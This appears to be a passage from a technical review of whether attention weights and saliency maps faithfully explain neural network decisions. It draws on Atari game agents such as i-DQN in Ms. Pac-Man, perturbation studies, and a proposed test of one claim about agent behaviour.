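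*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tests whether high weights fall on the vectors that contain the most information about the output. The match was best for an LSTM encoder with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network instead of a dot product. But the order of nearly equal weights was unreliable, which is a reason not to rank the 50 neighbours in Neural Episodic Control when their weights are all around 2%.

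The i-DQN avoids the problem of near-identical vectors because its stored values are fixed and spread between −25 and 25. Moving weight from one end of this range to the other must change the Q-value.

### Shifting attention in recent models

Two 2026 studies changed the attention in trained models and measured the effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether language models rely on attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation to retain context. They increased the score of each of these tokens by up to 2 before the softmax, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16–24%.

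GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters showed no significant improvement. OPT, which is about the same size as that Llama, did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones. A larger Llama model did worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive.

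The percentages make the intervention look stronger than it was. The average weight on one of these tokens rose from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, so most of the attention stayed where it was. The shift was also confirmed only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

The comparison between OPT and the smaller Llama is evidence against their other main argument, that how fast attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. They cite it as their best evidence, but OPT's attention falls less, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT retrieved the right name more often (84.0% against 58.5%), as we would expect if attention did matter.

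In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector of fake speech in which six groups of hand-designed acoustic features attend to 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. The average attention map was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between maps from different samples of the test recordings.

Won then zeroed the layers in the attention one at a time. For replayed recordings of real speech, zeroing a more heavily attended layer tended to raise the error rate more (rank correlation +0.62). For synthetic speech, there was no clear relationship (−0.28, p = 0.35). Removing the whole attention branch raised the error rate on replays from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%.

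The two correlations are imprecise because they come from 13 layers and one trained model. Still, the synthetic-speech result is a good example of a stable map that reveals little about the decision. The detector also sends an average of the layers directly to its classifier, so it can use them without attention.

A component may still matter even if removing it alone leaves the output unchanged. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both does a lot of damage. An agent with two memory entries for the same event could make the same decision when either entry is deleted, even though the decision depended on the event.

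### The verdict depends on how inputs are removed

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show that how tokens are removed can also determine the result. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attention, remove the others and measure how much of the prediction survives. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The "win rate" is the share of random sets that the attention-based selection beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

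Removing tokens can mean deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts, and the two methods can give different results. For example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which keeps (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the phrase's rise above the empty-text score. Replacing the same words instead gives 0.61, which keeps only 39%.

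Basu and Chakraborty tested attention in seven language models on four tasks, using two methods of removal, deletion and replacement. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the win rate passed their 55% threshold for positive evidence with one method but not the other. The gap was largest for a Llama model judging how two sentences are related. Its win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, both rates were about 77%.

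On long film reviews, replacement gave a higher win rate than deletion for most models, perhaps because deleting most of a long text leaves something very unnatural. Neither method is consistently stricter, so agreement between them is better evidence than a high score from one.

The random sets are just as important, because removing four fifths of a text damages most predictions. In four of the 28 combinations, attention did worse than random choice when the rest of the text was deleted. A similar test for a game-playing agent could keep the most heavily attended parts of the screen, fill the rest in two different ways and compare the results with those from keeping randomly chosen parts of the same size.

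### How many sets of weights give the same Q-value?

When an agent's stored values are fixed, we can calculate how much the weights can vary without changing the Q-value. If an action has N keys, its N weights must sum to 1, and the weighted sum of its stored values must equal the Q-value. As long as the Q-value lies strictly between the lowest and highest stored values, each condition removes one dimension, leaving a family of weights with N − 2 dimensions.

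With stored values of −20, 0 and 20, the weights can change along one dimension without changing the Q-value. For example, every set of weights of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.5, gives a Q-value of 0. An i-DQN action has 20 keys, so its weights can change along 18 dimensions without affecting its Q-value. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which makes 162 dimensions in total. The weights can change even more without changing the agent's choice, because the Q-values can also change as long as the same action has the highest one.

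The objection about learnable weights applies here too. The weights for one action depend on 19 differences between dot products, which makes 171 for nine actions. The embedding has 256 numbers, so unless the keys are linearly dependent, some embedding could produce any combination of positive weights. But the encoder may never produce that embedding from a real screen, so the existence of the family doesn't show that the trained agent's weights vary within it.

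The i-DQN's distributional loss narrows the family of weights during training. Suppose the target for the three keys is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Weights of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) give the same Q-value of 0, but their cross-entropy with the target is 1.55, compared with 1.04 for weights that match it. For each target, only the matching weights minimise this loss, and they are a single point in the 18-dimensional family.

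In practice the narrowing is incomplete, because the target comes from the agent's own forecast for the next state, which may be wrong, and because the diversity loss pushes the weights towards other patterns. One could check this by training several agents with the same stored values and comparing their weights on the same screens, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with random seeds. Since the stored values are fixed, each key would have the same label in every agent, which would make the comparison easy.

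The distributional loss also affects only which weights the agent learns. Replacing a trained agent's weights with others from the same family would not change its Q-values or its choice of action. During training, the spread of the weights matters slightly because of the exploration bonus. The weights can still vary in 17 dimensions when both the Q-value and the spread are fixed.

The weights can be meaningful as a forecast even though they aren't unique. The agent doesn't use the differences within a family when it compares Q-values.

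### A large weight can make a small contribution

The key with the highest weight may not contribute most to the Q-value, because each key contributes its weight times its stored value. Suppose an action has two keys, with stored values of 0.5 and 20 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The Q-value is 0.45 + 2 = 2.45, and the key with the lower weight accounts for 82% of it.

The shares calculated from these products depend on where the scale of returns starts, so the products have a drawback as a replacement for the weights. Adding 10 to every stored value raises every action's Q-value by 10, because each action's weights sum to 1. The choice between actions stays the same, but the second key's share falls to 24%.

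| Stored value | Weight | Share of Q-value | Share after adding 10 | Change in Q-value if the key is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% | 76% | +17.55 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 82% | 24% | −1.95 |

The last column, calculated on the assumption that the removed key's weight goes to the other key, is the same before and after adding 10. By this measure, the heavily weighted key matters more, even though it supplied only 18% of the original Q-value. The columns measure different things, and none of them explains why the agent preferred this action to another.

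An explanation of the agent's decision has to compare the actions. Suppose the stored values are −20, 0 and 20 again, and the weights are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) for moving right and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for moving left. The Q-values are 6 and 2, so the agent moves right. Both actions have the same weight on 20, but moving right has a higher Q-value because it has less weight on −20 and more on 0.

This can be done for any number of keys. Put the stored values in ascending order, and let Gᵢᵃ be the total weight that action a has on values above vᵢ. Then

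Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σᵢ (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ)(Gᵢᵃ − Gᵢᵇ)

Each term is the part of the difference that comes from one step up the scale. In the example, the step from −20 to 0 contributes 20 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 4, and the step from 0 to 20 contributes nothing. Adding a constant to every stored value changes none of the terms. If the weights are good forecasts, a person could fairly say the agent moved right to avoid a bad outcome rather than to pursue a very good one.

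Displaying only the chosen action's weights would hide this. The largest of those weights, 0.5, is on the key with a stored value of 0, so it adds nothing to the Q-value of 6. A useful display would show the weights for the chosen action beside those for the action with the next-highest Q-value.

### A two-part definition of faithfulness

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these concerns into a definition. They call an explanation faithful for a given model, a given set of interventions and a given margin of error if it meets two conditions:

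1. *Agreement:* its importance scores predict the effects of the interventions within that margin.
2. *Validity:* the interventions are of a kind the model was trained on.

The second condition suits their own language model, Steerling-8B, because it was trained on incomplete text, filling in masked tokens. But Basu and Chakraborty's results support the condition independently. If a model was never trained on text with most of its words deleted or replaced, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar as well as because the words are gone.

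**Removing a key.** If we delete key j from an i-DQN action and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the Q-value changes by

wⱼ(Q − vⱼ) / (1 − wⱼ)

A key's weight alone isn't enough to predict how much deleting the key changes the Q-value. If the stored values are −20, 0 and 20 and their weights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, deleting the middle key leaves the Q-value at 0, even though that key has most of the weight. The weight, the stored value and the Q-value together predict the change exactly, so they satisfy agreement.

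Deleting keys fails the validity condition because the i-DQN always trained with all 20. This matters less than it would in most networks, since only fixed arithmetic follows the softmax, so no learned layer receives unfamiliar input. Dropping random keys during training would fix the problem.

A key set to zeros can still receive attention, unlike a deleted key. Its dot product becomes 0, so its score before rescaling becomes e⁰ = 1. A key that had a dot product of −3, and so a score of 0.05, would gain weight. Won's layer removals may have had a similar side effect, because in the printed formula a zeroed layer can still receive a share of the attention.

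Moving an amount ε of weight from key i to key j changes the Q-value by ε(vⱼ − vᵢ), so agreement is again exact. Researchers could satisfy validity by using weights that the agent produced on another real screen. In the i-DQN, though, this would only confirm the formula.

The test is more informative when learned layers process the result of the read, as in Mott and colleagues' agent or a Decision Transformer. But its results may then be invalid, because the test may give those layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

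The i-DQN's weights refer to returns, not to places on the screen, so they don't predict what will happen if a ghost disappears from the image. An explanation has to add a claim about the image before anyone can test it for agreement. Annasamy and Sycara's memorisation hypothesis is one such claim, and it implies that moving Pac-Man to one of the blobs in a decoded key should raise that key's weight.

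For the test to be valid, the altered screen should look like one the agent could have seen in training. Removing a ghost and drawing the empty corridor behind it probably meets this condition, but covering the ghost with a grey square doesn't. Changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the screen would be safer than editing pixels.

Under this condition, an explanation could pass every valid test and still be wrong about a maze layout the agent has never seen. That error would not count as a failure under the definition, even though people might most want to know what the agent will do in an unfamiliar maze.

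## Do the explanations survive when the game is changed?

Some explanations survive, but researchers have seldom checked. In a few altered games, the i-DQN behaved consistently with its decoded keys, and Mott and colleagues' agent reacted sensibly to an enemy where it had never encountered one. But *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that only 3 of 46 published claims about what game-playing agents were doing were accompanied by experiments.

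### Three tests for memorisation

Annasamy and Sycara thought that the yellow blobs in their decoded keys were Pac-Man positions that the agent had memorised. If so, the agent should keep making its old moves when something else on the screen changes. To test this, they created a few new game states by playing the game by hand, because their software gave them no access to the game's internal state.

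Annasamy and Sycara set up a Ms. Pac-Man state with an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent passed the pellet and repeated its training moves. Its attention weights were highly concentrated at first, and Annasamy and Sycara infer that the embedding probably didn't represent the pellet at all. The test doesn't establish that, because an embedding can represent a pellet that makes little difference to any dot product. They could have tested the inference by decoding the embedding of the altered screen, and a pellet in the decoded image would have refuted it.

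In Space Invaders, the trained agent tends to shoot from the far left, which clears a roughly triangular group of aliens and takes the agent to the next level. When the triangle was turned upside down, the agent used the same approach and failed to clear the aliens. This failure is better evidence of a fixed habit than the skipped pellet, which is worth only 10 points and which the agent might come back for later.

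In another test, Annasamy and Sycara took four training screens on which the agent had chosen four different actions, and combined them by keeping each pixel's brightest value. The result shows Pac-Man in several places at once, which can't happen in the game. The attention map strongly highlighted all four actions, and the saliency maps for each action highlighted nearly the same regions as on the original screens. They conclude that the keys respond independently to Pac-Man being in particular parts of the maze, regardless of how objects relate to each other.

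The i-DQN's design allows this because each action has its own read and the actions don't compete for weight. The composite also comes closest to testing the hypothesis about Pac-Man's position. But it also combines the ghosts and pellets of the four screens, and any of these might have triggered the keys. Pasting a second Pac-Man into an otherwise unchanged screen would have isolated the effect of his position. Because the composite is unlike anything the agent trained on, the agent's response to it may also be a poor guide to normal play.

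It is plausible, then, that the agent mostly repeats what worked in training. Annasamy and Sycara argue that it had no incentive to learn how Pac-Man, pellets and ghosts interact because features specific to its training situations were enough. Their supplement includes a Ms. Pac-Man example for a Double DQN, so the table of keys probably isn't the cause.

A few hand-made cases can't show how often this happens. If an agent ignores three extra pellets out of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on how often it eats such pellets is still 63%. If it ignored twenty out of twenty, the limit would fall to 14%. These limits assume that the researchers chose the cases without knowing how the agent would behave, but Annasamy and Sycara designed theirs after watching it play. Knowing how often the agent turns aside for a pellet in a familiar state would also help.

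### A fish in the wrong place

Mott and colleagues ran a similar test on their attention agent and got the opposite result. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine and shoots at enemies that arrive in regular patterns. At the start of an episode, they pasted into the frames an extra fish coming from the left, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent then turned back and fired again.

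The game itself had no fish at that spot, so the agent was almost certainly reacting to the pasted pixels. In this design the current frame can affect the action only through the attention reads, so the fish must have affected it through them. It is less certain that the brightest cells were responsible, because neighbouring cells also contain information about the fish. Setting the weights on the fish to zero and seeing whether the agent still fired would have tested the map.

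The fish was a familiar enemy that appeared at a new time and place, so the test shows that the agent could recognise a known object in a new situation, at least in the one sequence that Mott and colleagues display. It doesn't show that attention over the screen generalises better than a table of keys, because the two agents differ in almost every other way. For example, Mott and colleagues trained the agents in their comparison of query types for 2 billion frames, 200 times as many as the i-DQN had. The tests differ too, since ignoring a fish is much more dangerous than ignoring a pellet.

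### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Tests like these were rare. Atrey and colleagues went through 90 papers that cited work on saliency maps, which they took to include attention maps, and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. These 11 papers treated bright areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, went on to explain its behaviour in 40, and included an experiment for only three.

Two of those three are the i-DQN's pellet and Space Invaders tests. The survey lists them under saliency maps, although decoded keys had suggested them. The third is about a Seaquest agent that didn't seem to have learned to surface when its oxygen was low. The researchers ran the agent several times, and it mostly died of suffocation.

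No experiment tested any of the nine claims based on attention maps. Five of the claims came from Mott and colleagues, including the ones about scanning and trip-wires, and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The fish experiment isn't in the list, perhaps because it tests the general question of whether the agent acts on what it attends to, not any of these specific claims.

Some claims were too vague to test. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. Many people think Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In three parts, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has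 learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

A researcher can then change the game and see whether the claim still holds. Atrey and colleagues change the game's internal state and let the game draw the new screen, because blurring part of the screen produces an image the game would never show. Changing the state can alter too much, though. Teleporting the player, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy, so they prefer changes that leave the relevant concept intact, such as reflecting a symmetrical screen.

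### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

They applied this method to three claims, using Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state researchers can edit. The agents were ordinary convolutional networks without attention. For each agent, they made saliency maps in three ways, by taking gradients, by blurring patches and by masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still didn't reappear. The saliency evidently depended on location, which counts against a general ability to recognise tunnels,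 though the agent might still aim at tunnels in some places. They measured only saliency in this experiment, so we don't know whether the agent aimed at the tunnel in its new position.

The other two claims concern Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, using the saliency maps made by masking objects.

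| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.27 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5–20 steps | 0.14 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1–20 per step | 0.12 | 0.00015 |

Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these correlations is significant, but three are, according to the p-values in their appendix. The discrepancy matters little, because successive steps of a game aren't independent and even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be automatic. When an agent died early, they froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which shifts both measures together.

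The result supports saliency maps more than the paper suggests. The maps highlighted the score, and tampering with the score made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on it. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score, or how badly it would play when the score was wrong.

The last claim came from watching the maps, in which enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which would make sense if the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency were weak and differed in sign, and the two clearest were −0.28 and +0.12. (Another is printed as −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 implies about −0.03.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

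In the maps made by blurring, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation was significant, at −0.13. Something other than distance probably produced most of the original pattern, such as where in the maze close encounters tend to happen. The researchers again measured saliency rather than escapes, so the agent may have been good at avoiding nearby enemies.

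These case studies apply to attention weights only by analogy, because an attention weight is part of the agent's own computation. But concluding from a bright tunnel that the agent aims at tunnels is the same inference with either kind of display. Mott and colleagues' agent would also be harder to test, because it remembers earlier frames. Atrey and colleagues expect their method to work poorly on agents with such a memory when researchers change the game repeatedly.

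### Linking saliency to behaviour

Beylier and colleagues, in a study revised in 2026, cite the survey and try to avoid the problems it found. They use "attention" to mean saliency, not the weights of a read. They compute saliency mainly by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. To profile each agent, they add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 inputs.

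Profiles are easier to compare than pictures. Beylier and colleagues track the profiles through training, compare agents that differ in a known way, repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods, and run behavioural tests.

In Breakout, they recoloured the bricks, which ruined the DQN's play. As a sensible control, they also recoloured the score display and part of the wall, which together covered a similar number of pixels but received little saliency. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

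They also varied the size of the DQN's replay memory to find out why it relied on the bricks. About 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks with a large memory and about 25% with a small one. DQNs with a smaller memory also coped better with recoloured bricks. Each average came from only three agents, and the effect was weaker in a distributional version of DQN. Still, the saliency and the behaviour changed together when they altered one feature of training, which is better evidence of a link than a difference between two algorithms.

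The researchers also built two versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, only ball 1 affected the reward. In the other, the agent also gained a point for hitting ball 2. Agents had more saliency on ball 1 in the first version and on ball 2 in the second. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls, and the agents mostly went for the one with more saliency. The preference stayed the same when the balls swapped colours. The profiles predicted the choice, but anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted it too. Less obviously, agents kept some saliency on ball 2, and still hit it at times, even when it earned nothing.

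The evidence is weaker for a simulated arm that has to press the button matching the colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in the same places, most of the saliency fell on the inputs for the arm's own position and movement, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the reaching movements. Agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). But those agents hardly learned the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. A repeat of the analysis with gradient-based maps was also inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents that had trained with fixed ones.

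Object profiles depend on labels that researchers choose in advance, and they can't easily represent a relation such as the distance between a ghost and the player. They also partly reflect how objects look. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong gave it a larger share of the saliency even before the agent had learned anything.

### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights is a useful control because appearance and architecture can produce a pattern without any learning. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) used this control on neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. At each step, the network chooses the next customer, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times.

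These solvers very probably learned by reinforcement learning, although they don't play games. Afifi mentions a cost in the reward during training and says the method works on any such solver trained through the interface of *RL4CO* (2023), a library for reinforcement learning on problems of this kind. *POMO+* (2025) reports that an earlier attention-based routing model by Kool and others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

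Afifi compared three methods of attributing a solver's choice to its inputs, and they gave different results. For a solver with a standard attention encoder, plain gradients assigned about 60% of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients, a related method, ranked time windows first, with over 40%. Yet the methods did about equally well in a deletion test, which perturbed the customer ranked most important. With plain gradients, this changed the choice in 46–52% of steps, depending on the solver, and the averages for the three methods were within two percentage points of each other.

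The deletion test perturbs a whole customer, including the customer's demand and time window, so it can't separate their effects. Two methods could pick the same customer for different reasons and get the same result. Matching results therefore don't show that contradictory explanations are equally faithful. Settling the disagreement would require changing only the time windows or only the demands.

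For the control, Afifi repeated the deletion test on copies of the solvers with random weights:

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 47% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% | 3.5 |

Afifi concludes that part of the importance found for the attention solver comes from its architecture rather than learning. That may be right, but a random network's choices are nearly arbitrary, so a small disturbance can change them. Perturbing the top customer lowered the log-probability of the choice by an average of 6.18 in the trained attention solver and 0.01 in its random copy. This difference is much clearer than the ratio of 1.7. Perturbing randomly chosen customers in the trained solver would be a good further control.

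The explanations also depended on the training run. When solvers of the same design started from different random weights, their explanations ranked the same customer as most important only about half the time.

### Testing one claim about Ms. Pac-Man

The proposed procedure below combines these methods. No one has reported running it. It uses Mott and colleagues' claim that their agent scans the paths ahead of Pac-Man and takes another if it finds a ghost. Atrey and colleagues list this claim as untested.

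1. **State the claim so that it can fail.** When attention is bright along the corridor that Pac-Man is about to enter, the agent is checking it for ghosts, and it will turn away if there is one. The claim fails if putting a ghost there doesn't make the agent turn away more often.
2. **Choose the cases by a fixed rule.** For example, take the first 100 approaches to a junction in which at least 20% of one map's weight is on the next corridor, the corridor is empty, and a ghost has just passed a fork that leads to it. Save the game and the agent's two LSTM memories as they were when the ghost reached the fork.
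3. **Change the game state.** Restart from the fork, send the ghost into the corridor and let the game draw every frame. A ghost that suddenly appeared there would be unlike anything in training. Let the agent play until it has passed the junction, because its queries can't respond to the ghost until the step after it comes into view.
4. **Run comparisons from the same saved states.** Replay the unchanged game, since the agent chooses actions partly at random and sometimes turns away anyway. Then send in a ghost that Pac-Man can eat. If the agent avoids this one too, it isn't responding to danger. Also repeat step 3 at junctions where the next corridor was dark in all four maps. If the agent turns away just as often there, the earlier brightness didn't matter.
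5. **Intervene on the read.** With the dangerous ghost in the corridor, replace the keys and stored values of the corridor's cells with those from the unchanged game. Replacing only the stored values isn't enough, because the weights could still shift to the ghost's cell and pass on its location. Include the surrounding cells, which also contain information about the ghost. As a control, replace the same number of cells elsewhere. For an agent that reads a memory of past events, swap the entry with the high weight instead.
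6. **Repeat with other networks.** Use several separately trained agents, and print the maps of an untrained one for the same screens. If its maps are also bright along the corridors, the brightness may come from the maze's appearance.

The table shows how to interpret some possible results. The percentages are invented and give how often the agent turns away from the corridor.

| Unchanged game | Dangerous ghost | Edible ghost | Dangerous ghost, read replaced | Interpretation |
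|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 18% | 22% | The agent avoids danger that it detects by reading the corridor |
| 20% | 60% | 58% | 22% | It reads the corridor but avoids any ghost there |
| 20% | 60% | 18% | 59% | It avoids danger but detects the ghost in some other way |
| 20% | 22% | 19% | 21% | The ghost makes little difference, so the claim fails |

One run per version at 100 junctions would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 60%, since the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take over a thousand junctions.
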